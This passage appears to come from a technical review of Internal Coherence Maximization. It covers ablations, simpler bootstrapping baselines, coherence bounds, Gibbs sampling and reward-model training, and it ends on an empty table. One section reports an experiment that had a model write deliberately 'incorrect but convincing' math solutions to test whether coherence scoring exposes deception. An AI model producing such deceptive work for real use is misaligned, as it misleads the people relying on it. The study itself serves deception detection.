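ICM shows the base model examples of the task, reuses the model's own predictions in later prompts, applies consistency rules, and searches for labels with high mutual predictability. Any of these could raise accuracy on its own. Researchers separate their effects with ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of a method and measure what changes.

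### Removing the rules and spoiling the start

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which the rules are meant to prevent. Across tasks, the best runs without rules were often as accurate as before, but results varied more because more runs ended with a single label for every example. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of the score. They suggested that it also enforces subtler kinds of consistency, which would be hard to write as rules.

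The two datasets may differ because the model readily labels many TruthfulQA claims False, which keeps some False labels in the prompt. Alpaca's claims are less clear-cut. If the model tends to answer True when two responses are similar in quality, it will label both "A is better" and "B is better" True, and the prompt will gradually fill with True labels.

ICM's results might also have depended on lucky starting labels. It starts with eight random labels, which will all be wrong only about once in 256 runs, so ordinary experiments would rarely show how it performs from such a bad start. Wen and colleagues tested random, entirely correct and entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation, and wrong labels lowered it only moderately. But the TruthfulQA rule contained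 information from the answer key, which may have made it easier to recover from early mistakes. The same test on GSM8K-verification would be more convincing.

### Equally accurate labels with random mistakes

A third ablation tested whether base models simply tolerate bad labels, in which case any labels about as accurate as ICM's would work as well. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the mistakes placed at random, and put each set in prompts for Llama. ICM's labels gave substantially better results every time. Mahbub and colleagues later found the same pattern with labels for the opinions of particular groups.

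Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 100 labels for math solutions are wrong. ICM's mistakes will tend to be incorrect solutions that look right to the model, so the labels in the prompt still appear to follow one imperfect standard. Random mistakes will include obviously correct solutions marked False, which makes it harder to infer that the labels are about correctness.

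This result shows that the usefulness of a set of labels depends on more than their accuracy. But producing useful labels may not require ICM's search, because any labels that come from the model's own predictions will have mistakes that fit patterns the model has learned. A comparison with equally accurate labels from a method that uses less compute would have tested whether the search itself matters.

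### Building simpler methods from the same parts

Shrivastava and colleagues listed five components that might explain ICM's performance and built simple methods from four of them, without directly optimizing mutual predictability.

| Component | Where it occurs in ICM | How the simple methods use it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | The eight starting labels | Put a few randomly labelled examples in every prompt |
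| Bootstrapping | New labels join the prompts for later ones | Use one round's predictions as the next round's examples |
| Confident predictions first | The search may reject uncertain labels until later | Reuse only the most confident predictions |
| Logical consistency | Repairs and the penalty for contradictions | Correct each round's predictions with the same rules |
| Mutual predictability | The main term of the score | Not optimized directly |

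**Random few-shot prompting** picks examples from the training set, marks half of them True and half False at random, and puts them before each test claim. The main results use two examples per prompt.

**Bootstrapping** starts with zero-shot predictions for a random subset of the training data. It then labels a new subset using prompts with eight of those predictions, four True and four False. Finally, the model judges the test claims using prompts with 128 of these newly labeled examples. More rounds or longer final prompts added at most one or two percentage points. Starting from random few-shot predictions instead of zero-shot ones also made little difference.

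**Confident bootstrapping** takes 512 predictions and keeps only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False ones. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, because the model's confident answers there were much more accurate than its average answer. After two rounds it was little better than ordinary bootstrapping.

**Enforcing consistency** uses the model's truth scores, which are positive when True is more probable than False. Suppose a solution to Beth's cookie problem ending in 6 scores 0.5, one ending in 3 scores 0.3, and another ending in 6 scores −0.1. Judged separately, the first two would be True and the third False. The consistent version marks the highest-scoring solution True, along with any other that has the same answer, and marks the rest False. This corrects two of the three labels. If no solution to a problem scores above zero, all of them are marked False.

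When Shrivastava and colleagues compared methods, they applied the rules to the training data but not the test data, because someone using the trained model may have only one answer to check. The rules would also have made the GSM8K-verification test much easier, because each test problem comes with exactly one right and one wrong solution.

They tested each source of labels by fine-tuning as well as by prompting. The model labelled 512 training examples, trained on them, and labelled the next 512 with its updated parameters. After three passes through the training set, it judged the test claims with no examples in the prompt. For bootstrapping, the labels came from prompts with 32 examples.

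### How much of the improvement the simple methods recover

Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy with golden labels. The ranges below are across datasets.

| Source of labels | Gap closed by prompting (%) | Gap closed by iterative fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot prompting | 53–93 | 62–96 |
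| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100 | 91–99 |

The two columns have different upper limits. On GSM8K-verification, prompting with golden labels reached about 68%, about ten points below fine-tuning on them, so closing the whole gap by prompting is a smaller achievement than closing it by fine-tuning.

By the same measure, ICM closes about 96% of the fine-tuning gap on GSM8K-verification and 97% on TruthfulQA, based on the accuracies Wen and colleagues published. Consistent bootstrapping is in the same range. The comparison isn't exact, because Shrivastava and colleagues used a better prompt format and took the ICM figures from the original study.

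Wen and colleagues' main baselines were a prompt with no examples, golden labels, and human labels. None of them used examples labeled at random or with the model's own predictions, so any benefit from simply having examples counted as a benefit of ICM.

### Why random labels help

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought Llama's accuracy within one percentage point of its accuracy with golden labels. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K-verification and 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the benefit must come from something else in the examples.

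Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had found this effect in older models, including GPT-3. With 16 examples per prompt, replacing correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than five points. They then changed other features of the examples to see which ones mattered:

- Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested.
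- Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, as it does in ICM.
- Leaving out the labels altogether, so that the prompt no longer paired texts with answers, removed most of the benefit.

Examples therefore show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out. The model already has much of the ability to match each text to the right answer.

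Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for these two functions in the attention heads of Llama 3 and other models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads mainly supported task recognition, which made the model answer with one of the labels in the prompt. Others supported task learning, which here means choosing the right label among them. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but most answers were still valid labels.

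Yang and colleagues also added the recognition heads' output from prompts with examples to the model's activations on prompts without any. Accuracy rose to about the level it reached with examples, so they attribute poor zero-shot performance mainly to weak task recognition. This explains only part of the effect in the ICM experiments. Those experiments compare only the probabilities of "True" and "False", so a model can't lose accuracy by answering with an invalid label. The examples must also make the comparison between the two labels more reliable, perhaps by making it clear that the model should judge the claim rather than continue the text.

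On GSM8K-verification, accuracy with random labels never got above about 61%, while accuracy with golden labels kept rising, reaching 68% with 16 examples. On the task of predicting a blogger's gender, prompts with random labels did significantly worse than prompts with no examples. The model was already about 75% accurate on that task without examples, so seeing the format could improve its accuracy less, and misleading labels could reduce it more.

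### Why the examples need both labels

The simple methods always put equal numbers of True and False labels in the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall sharply when labels are unbalanced. In one task, base models labelled short descriptions of animals "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples in the prompt were labelled "cat", six small models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. One model with eight billion parameters was still right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels, but never with eight.

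These figures count only descriptions of dogs, so they exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy: a model that always answers "cat" would be right about every cat. But such a model's answers provide no information, and any method that reuses its own labels risks the same problem. If the early labels are mostly True, the next ones will probably be True as well, and each round makes the imbalance worse. ICM's prompts can contain over a hundred examples, many more than Liu used. That might weaken the effect, but the collapse on Alpaca without consistency rules suggests that it doesn't eliminate it.

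### What consistency adds

Enforcing consistency on zero-shot predictions, which use no examples in the prompt, produced labels that worked nearly as well as golden labels for fine-tuning on Alpaca and GSM8K-verification, but not on TruthfulQA.

Alpaca shows why the simple consistency rule can help so much. Suppose the model gives a truth score of 1.2 to the claim that response A is better and 0.8 to the claim that response B is better. It labels both claims True, so exactly one label is right, whichever response is better. A model that did this for every pair would be 50% accurate, even if it always gave the correct claim the higher score. The consistency rule uses the difference between the two scores and ignores their shared bias towards True. This could explain how a model with a zero-shot accuracy of about 50% can produce good training labels without seeing any examples.

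The same reasoning suggests that, besides removing contradictions, the rules turn a judgment about one claim into a comparison between several. A model may be able to rank answers before it can correctly draw the line between True and False. The rules therefore help most when the dataset has several competing answers to each question, and someone has to collect those answers.

### Is mutual predictability still at work?

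Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that consistent bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without ever calculating it. Each new label is the one the model finds most probable given the labels in the prompt, so the labels tend to become easier to predict from one another. Their results therefore show that explicitly searching for high mutual predictability adds little on these tasks, but not that mutual predictability is unimportant.

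Qiu and colleagues describe the connection mathematically for a version of bootstrapping that adds one label at a time. Let *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the labels in the order in which the model chooses them. If it draws each one at random according to its probability given the earlier ones, then the chance of getting a particular labelling is

*p*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*(*y*<sub>3</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) × …

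This product is the joint probability of the labels, and Qiu and colleagues call its logarithm coherence. Bootstrapping of this kind therefore produces coherent labellings more often than incoherent ones, though it doesn't search for the most coherent one. Qiu and colleagues proved that it closely approximates a search that favours coherence only mildly, but the guarantee weakens as the search concentrates on the most coherent labellings.

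Shrivastava and colleagues ran only a few rounds and chose the most probable label instead of drawing one at random, so the proof doesn't apply exactly to their procedure. It still makes their result less surprising, because if bootstrapping already reaches fairly coherent labels, a search that uses more compute has less room to improve them.

Probes provide similar evidence. Shrivastava and colleagues think their probe based on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS because both methods push the scores of the two classes far apart. Predicting labels from one another may therefore be less distinctive than it looks, at least when the classes are already well separated in the activations.

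### Larger training sets

Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K-verification and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. This raised the accuracy of fine-tuning on golden labels by roughly 10 percentage points, but the simple methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

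They think golden labels at this scale teach the model something new, while the unsupervised methods can only bring out what it already knows. If they are right, the near-match with golden labels at 2,000 examples would reflect the small amount of training as well as the quality of the labels. Two thousand correct answers may be enough to show the model what the task is but too few to improve its judgment much.

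The collapses probably have a different cause, which is that frequent relabelling gives a small bias more chances to reinforce itself. With batches of 512, the model relabels data with its updated parameters four or five times per pass through about 2,000 examples, but about 59 times per pass through 30,000. Fixing all the labels before training prevented the collapse, which fits this explanation. But the larger dataset still brought no benefit with fixed labels, and for zero-shot predictions with enforced consistency, this approach worked significantly worse than iterative labelling on the small dataset.

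Nobody has reported testing ICM itself on 30,000 examples of these tasks. The original search would need about 450 million runs of the model, and its prompts could not hold all the examples. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models using their scalable variant, increasing the number of unlabelled examples from 512 to 5,000 raised average accuracy on a standard test from 63% to 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 74% to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They expected further gains, since unlabelled data is practically unlimited. The results of the simple methods are a reason to doubt this, because a method that draws only on what the model already knows should stop improving at some point. It is unknown whether ICM had reached that point at 5,000 examples.

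### Leaked answers on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the dataset where the consistency rule is in doubt, because it came from the golden labels. In the question about European cities, for example, recognizing London as a capital was enough to give the other three cities the right label. The rule could therefore raise accuracy without the model judging the answers any better.

Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable with the original ones, so the leak also affects their figures for consistent methods on TruthfulQA. The obvious replacement, a rule that two different answers cannot both be true, would often be wrong because a question can have several correct answers in different words.

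Wen and colleagues found that results got only moderately worse in the first ablation, which removed the leaked information along with the rule. Most of ICM's improvement on TruthfulQA therefore probably doesn't come from the leak. But the leak might explain why ICM comes so close to golden labels, since a moderate loss would be enough to open a clear gap.

### The prompt fault and the failed reproductions

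The original prompts also ended with an extra space, which complicates the comparison. Removing the space helped prompts with random labels more than prompts with no examples, so the original format understated the benefit of a few examples, even with random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues could not check whether the space had also lowered ICM's accuracy, because they could not get ICM to work reliably.

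Label accuracy in the Alpaca run fell from about 75% to about 46%, which is compatible with guessing on 256 examples, so the search lost practically all the accuracy it had gained. Qiu and colleagues saw a related problem in their coherence experiments, where optimizing too hard for coherence made the search settle on a narrow set of answers too soon. They limited this by optimizing less aggressively and stopping early.

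Early stopping normally relies on a validation set, examples with known answers used to detect when accuracy starts to fall. ICM is meant for tasks without such answers, so reporting the 75% peak on Alpaca would assume a stopping point that its users could not identify.

A small validation set would not solve the problem either. Fifty trusted labels would probably reveal a fall from 75% to 46%, but detecting the smaller fall on author gender, from 65% to 60%, could take hundreds. Anyone with fifty trusted labels could also put them straight into a prompt. On GSM8K-verification, prompting reached its highest accuracy, about 68%, with just 16 golden labels.

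Another option is to stop according to ICM's own score, which needs no labels. This would work only if the score fell when accuracy did, but the search is designed to keep raising the score. If the score rises while the labels get worse, it is a poor measure of label quality at that stage. If the score falls, the search is failing to raise it as designed. The accuracy curves alone don't show which problem is occurring, and the two would need different fixes.

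### What belongs to ICM and what belongs to simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues used different methods to confirm the original study's broadest claim, that a base model can label about 2,000 examples of these tasks without any correct answers and learn almost as much from its own labels as from golden labels. The claim therefore no longer depends on code that others have struggled to run. ICM also isn't needed to beat human annotators at predicting an author's gender, since bootstrapping with either confident predictions or enforced consistency did as well as prompts with golden labels on that task.

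The evidence that the search itself helps is much weaker. Examples in the prompt, repeated prediction and consistency rules account for most of the improvement, and all three take little compute. One of ICM's inventors, who supervised the follow-up work, commented under Wen and colleagues' post that he had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

ICM's search could still be worth running on tasks where zero-shot predictions are a poor starting point or where nobody can write useful consistency rules. To test this, researchers would need to run ICM and consistent bootstrapping several times each, on the same data with the same prompts, and compare the final labels rather than the best labels reached during each run.

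## Why should a coherent labelling be a correct one?

ICM looks for labels that are easy to predict from one another, but it isn't obvious why such labels should be correct. Qiu and colleagues argue that labels that fit together under a pretrained model have a short description, and that a labelling with a short description is unlikely to match a set of trusted labels by luck. They prove results of this kind for cases where some trusted labels exist, but have only a conjecture for cases with none, which ICM is meant for.

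### Coherence as a number of bits

Coherence is the logarithm of the joint probability of a set of answers, here in base 2:

*χ* = log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>*n*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

The order of the answers doesn't affect this sum in probability theory, but it has some effect in a language model, because rearranging the examples in a prompt can change the model's predictions. Qiu and colleagues treat order-independence as an approximation and don't know how large the error is.

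Coherence is the negative of the number of bits needed to write down the labels, using a code that gives shorter codewords to labels to which the model assigns a higher probability. The most coherent labelling is therefore the one with the shortest description. A label with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A set of 100 True-or-False labels takes 100 bits if the model gives each a probability of 1/2, but only about 15 if it gives each a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones.

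Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions: which sauce do you use on burgers, and which do you dip fries in? Suppose the model gives the possible pairs of answers these probabilities:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Fries: other** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mayo has a probability of 0.30, while mustard and "other" have 0.35 each. Mayo is also the least likely answer for fries, so picking the most popular answer to each question separately would never give mayo. But mayo on both foods has a joint probability of 0.30 and takes 1.74 bits to encode, whereas mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits. The most coherent pair is therefore made up of the least popular answer to each question.

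A search for coherence could correct a model's mistakes. The model may give the wrong answer to each of several questions when they are asked separately, yet assign the right answers a higher probability as a set. The search can also introduce mistakes, when wrong answers fit together better than right ones.

### How coherence differs from mutual predictability

Mutual predictability conditions each label on all the others, not only the earlier ones. In the sauce example, mayo scores higher on both measures. Given that someone puts mayo on one food, the model assigns a probability of 1 to mayo on the other, so the pair has a mutual predictability of 0, the highest possible value. Mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.5 given the other, so that pair has a mutual predictability of −2.

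The two measures can also disagree. Suppose that 1% of people put curry sauce on both foods and nobody puts it on just one. The curry pair would have a mutual predictability of 0, the same as mayo, because each answer makes the other certain. Its coherence would be only −6.6, because the first curry answer is improbable and no earlier answer supports it. Mutual predictability can therefore give the highest possible score to answers supported only by each other.

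The difference should shrink as the number of labels grows, because a model already given hundreds of labels will usually change its predictions very little when given more. Coherence also takes less compute to calculate, since a model can score a whole sequence of answers in one pass when each answer depends only on those before it.

### Searching by Gibbs sampling

To find coherent sets of answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique from statistics:

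1. Start with any answer to every question.
2. Pick one question at random and remove its answer.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their answers, and draw a new answer according to the model's probabilities.
4. Return to step 2.

In the long run, this procedure visits each set of answers in proportion to its joint probability, 2<sup>*χ*</sup>. To favour coherent sets more strongly, one can raise the model's probabilities to a power *β* before each draw and rescale them to add up to one. The procedure then visits each set in proportion to 2<sup>*βχ*</sup>. In the sauce example, it would visit the mayo pair 30% of the time with *β* = 1 and 68% with *β* = 4.

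The guarantee requires that the sampler can get from any set of answers to any other, and the zeros in the sauce table prevent this. Suppose it starts with mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. The mustard rules out mayo on the fries, and the ketchup rules out mayo on the burger. The sampler changes one answer at a time, so it never reaches the most coherent pair. Replacing the zeros with small probabilities would make the move possible but rare, and a high *β* would make it rarer still. The sampler can therefore get stuck for a long time, as ICM's search does, and there is no guarantee on how long it needs.

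Each step of Gibbs sampling needs only one new answer, whereas ICM rescores the whole labelling before accepting a change. This makes Gibbs sampling practical for open-ended answers, such as full solutions to math problems.

### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM

In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim. Qiu and colleagues describe this as Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" Each side replaces its argument with a new one, sampled in response to the opponent's latest argument. If the sides take turns, this is exactly the procedure above, so the debate tends towards pairs of arguments that already address each other. The equivalence doesn't cover the judge who usually decides the winner, and a coherent pair may still include a persuasive argument for the wrong side.

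Bootstrapping matches Gibbs sampling when *β* = 1 but becomes a poor approximation of it as *β* rises. ICM maximizes mutual predictability rather than coherence, so a theorem about coherence applies to ICM only to the extent that the two measures agree.

### What trusted labels guarantee

Suppose someone has trusted labels for *N* examples chosen at random. For any labelling, let *A* be its accuracy on all the examples and *Â* its accuracy on the trusted ones. Qiu and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every labelling satisfies

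|*A* − *Â*| ≤ √[(−2*χ* + log<sub>2</sub> e + log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*]

The right-hand side gets larger as the description gets longer. There are so many possible labellings that some will match the trusted labels by chance. But at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> of them can have a description of *k* bits or fewer, so a labelling that has a short description and matches many trusted labels probably reflects a real pattern.

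This suggests choosing the labelling with the highest value of *Â* minus the right-hand side, which acts as a penalty for long descriptions. If *χ*\* is the coherence of the correct labelling, the accuracy of the chosen one is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*)) / *N*], where *G* = −2*χ*\* + log<sub>2</sub> e

If the correct labelling takes 100 bits, *G* is 200 + 1.44 = 201.44. For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*) is 4.32. The numerator is then about 411.5. With 1,000 trusted labels, the guaranteed accuracy is 1 − √0.4115, or about 0.36, which is worse than guessing on a True-or-False task. With 10,000 trusted labels, it is about 0.80.

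These figures are lower than they need to be. With 1,000 trusted labels, the penalty for the correct labelling is 0.32, so its accuracy minus the penalty is 0.68. The chosen labelling's accuracy minus its penalty must be at least as high, so by the first inequality its true accuracy is at least 0.68. The same argument guarantees 0.90 with 10,000 trusted labels.

The number of bits needed to encode the correct labelling with the model matters more than these details. For 2,560 True-or-False examples, a total of 100 bits means that the model typically gives each correct label a probability of about 97% once it has seen the earlier ones. If the model could only guess, the correct labelling would take 2,560 bits, and even 2,560 trusted labels would not guarantee anything.

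### Which model should measure the description?

The length of a description depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about how to choose it. Let *P* be the model's probability distribution over labellings and *D* the distribution that produces the correct ones. Leaving out a term that becomes negligible, and taking the simplest case, the chosen labelling has an accuracy of at least

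E<sub>*D*</sub>[*A*] − √[2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*) / *N*] − √[2 / (*N* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*))] × (H(*D*) + KL(*D* ‖ *P*))

with probability 1 − *δ*. E<sub>*D*</sub>[*A*] is the average accuracy of labellings drawn from *D*. H(*D*), the entropy, is the average number of bits that a labelling drawn from *D* would cost under a perfect code. KL(*D* ‖ *P*) is the number of extra bits it costs on average because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Only this last quantity depends on the model, so the guarantee is highest for the model closest to *D*. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of H(*D*), which conflicts with an identity in the proof, but this doesn't change which model is best.)

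Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained language model is the natural choice because it has learned from the largest available sample. They add that the choice with the highest guaranteed minimum does not necessarily perform best, and they have not compared coherence with other ways of penalizing complicated labellings.

The theorem also applies only when log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*) is much larger than the description length. If describing a labelling takes about 100 bits, *δ* must be far below 2<sup>−100</sup>, which is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The theorem therefore ranks models by how well they protect against extremely bad luck, not by what would usually happen.

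### What happens without trusted labels?

The bound and the theorem both assume trusted labels, but ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the text used in pretraining takes their place. Let *T* be that text and *Y* a labelling. By the rules of probability,

log *p*(*Y* | *T*) + log *p*(*T*) = log *p*(*Y*) + log *p*(*T* | *Y*)

The text is fixed, so log *p*(*T*) is the same for every labelling. The most probable labelling for a pretrained model is therefore the one with the highest log *p*(*Y*) + log *p*(*T* | *Y*). The first term is higher for labellings with shorter descriptions, and the second is higher for labellings that help more in predicting the training text. This trade-off resembles the earlier one between a short description and agreement with trusted labels.

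Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two are equivalent if the number of unlabelled examples is in the right proportion to the amount of relevant training data. With too many unlabelled examples, the preference for short descriptions would outweigh the evidence from the text. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations, one of which is that the total training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors.

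Even if the conjecture is right, a language model approximates the distribution that produced its training text. That distribution is close to the one that produces correct answers only where the writers were mostly right. Elsewhere, a coherent labelling can reflect what people believe rather than what is true, which is also a problem for contrast-consistent search.

Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining already makes most conspiracy theories incoherent, because they contradict so much other text, and that better reasoners will notice more of the contradictions. They require only that the correct labelling be more coherent than an average one drawn from the model. But a search for the most coherent labelling could still return a wrong one. Suppose an average labelling takes 30 bits to encode, the correct one 20, and one that follows common misconceptions 15. The correct labelling meets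 the condition, but the search would return the one that follows misconceptions, because it takes the fewest bits.

There is some evidence that learning to predict text does not in itself favour truth over a consistent error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability the correct solution received compared with all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give it 50%.

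| Wrong solutions in the training data | Probability of the correct solution (%) |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0 |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8 |

These figures are for a model with 86 million parameters. The second row is slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions are shorter. Models with up to three billion parameters also showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

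The models did slightly favour the truth over one false rule of a different kind, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Making that rule longer to describe did not strengthen the preference, which counts against the simple idea that training favours whichever answers have the shortest description. Krestnikov's models were trained only on these problems, whereas ordinary text contains plenty of evidence against most false rules. The experiment is therefore most relevant to errors that the rest of the text doesn't contradict.

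### Experiments on coherence and accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence could expose deliberately misleading work. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, write honest solutions and "incorrect but convincing" ones to difficult applied mathematics problems, arranged in groups of about five related problems. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored the solutions.

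When the weak model scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probability. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the model scored them together, and this increase was larger for the honest solutions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which makes it fit poorly with work on related problems.

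However, coherence is the sum of these two measurements. The result supports the part that depends on how the solutions fit together, but the part that depends on each solution separately favoured the deceptive solutions. Also, GPT-5 wrote these on request, so they may be easier to detect than errors that arise naturally or that a model has learned to hide.

A second experiment used Gibbs sampling to improve a one-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K's school math problems. Each run had 100 questions and 40 rounds. In the most successful version of the original experiment, each round kept a random 25 of the current answers as examples in the prompt and redrew the other 75. A later repeat also tested the examples on 200 questions not used in the sampling. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

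| Questions tested | Accuracy at the start (%) | After 40 rounds (%) | Best round of each run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, same 100 questions | 24.9 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| Repeat, same 100 questions | 23.3 | 44.9 | 56.2 |
| Repeat, 200 other questions | 30.5 | 38.1 | 46.6 |

The figures in the last column are too optimistic, because picking the best round of each run requires the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues describe the two set-ups as the same, but their results differ by nine points after 40 rounds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The gain of nearly eight points on other questions is better evidence that the method does more than fit answers to one set of questions. Meta reports 44.4% accuracy for this model with Meta's own prompts, so the sampling may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had.

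Qiu and colleagues also compared different kinds of model as sources of the probabilities. They collected answers to open-ended research questions from eight chatbots and checked whether the more coherent answers came from the chatbots that people rated higher on LMArena, a site where users compare responses. As the scoring models got larger, the relationship strengthened most for base models, less for models trained to reason, and least for ordinary chat models. This fits the theorem, under which a model close to the original data is a better source of probabilities, but eight chatbots are a small sample, and user ratings are a rough substitute for truth.

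### Too much coherence

In the GSM8K experiment, Qiu and colleagues mixed the model's current probabilities equally with its probabilities from before sampling began, which made the sampler less likely to settle on a narrow set of poor answers.

Qiu and colleagues showed the same tendency more vividly by running 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They chose this example because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results. The example concerns style rather than correctness, but it shows that the answers can converge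 on a pattern that most of them did not start with.

Accuracy can also fall when a model learns to agree with itself on each question separately. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for giving its own most common answer to each math problem. At first, accuracy rose as much as it did when the model was rewarded for correct answers. Later it fell, even as the model agreed with itself more. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps.

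In another test, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong. Such rewards ignore how well the answers to different questions fit together, so they can't use some answers to correct another, as coherence might. But this training can still affect other questions, since training on problems with mostly wrong answers helped the model solve two problems it had not trained on.

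A more consistent model does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes than less consistent models with similar benchmark scores. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, so the finding is more useful for comparing models than for judging individual labels.

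### Reflective equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues compare the end point of a search for coherence with reflective equilibrium, a method in ethics that the philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. The method is to adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017) gives the example of someone who accepts the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a certain lie would not be. That person can resolve the conflict by revising the principle, the judgment or both.

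In a search over labels, the labels correspond to judgments about cases, and the principles are implicit in the model's predictions. A person who notices that a principle leads to absurd judgments can give it up, but the search revises only the labels, at least when it works through prompts. A mistaken pattern in the model therefore remains throughout the search and influences every label.

Philosophers have long questioned whether coherence is a sign of truth. Olsson (2025) reviews the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A set of beliefs can be coherent without any connection to the world, and an incompatible set may be just as coherent. Most coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. On one common view, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility but can't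 justify beliefs that have none. Qiu and colleagues' theory has a similar structure, in which trusted labels or the pretrained model supply the initial credibility.

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of statements as coherent if each one becomes more probable when all the others are assumed true. This is close to mutual predictability. Supporters of the idea compare such a set to testimony in court, where several witnesses who agree can justify a verdict that none could justify alone. The comparison works best when the witnesses have not influenced one another. ICM's labels all come from one model trained on one body of text, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

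## What happens when the labels are used to train an assistant?

ICM's labels can be used instead of human labels to train an assistant's reward model, so their strengths and mistakes can affect how the assistant behaves.

### From response pairs to an assistant

Wen and colleagues tried this at Anthropic. They started with 5,000 pairs of responses from the kind of data the company uses to train its assistants, and ignored the human labels.

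1. The Claude 4 Sonnet base model labelled the pairs, using the scalable variant of ICM. A one-sentence description told it to look for the more helpful, harmless and honest response.
2. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels.
3. They trained an assistant with reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. In each episode, the assistant writes a response and the reward model scores it.

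For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production human labels.

A reward model usually gives each response a score *r* and predicts that response A beats response B with probability *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>). For example, scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance of beating B. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelled choices more probable. The trained model can then score a single response to any prompt, which reinforcement learning requires.

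### How good were the reward models?

Wen and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right when it scores the better response higher, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Base model | ICM, 512 pairs (%) | ICM, 5,000 pairs (%) | Which labels did better with 5,000 pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
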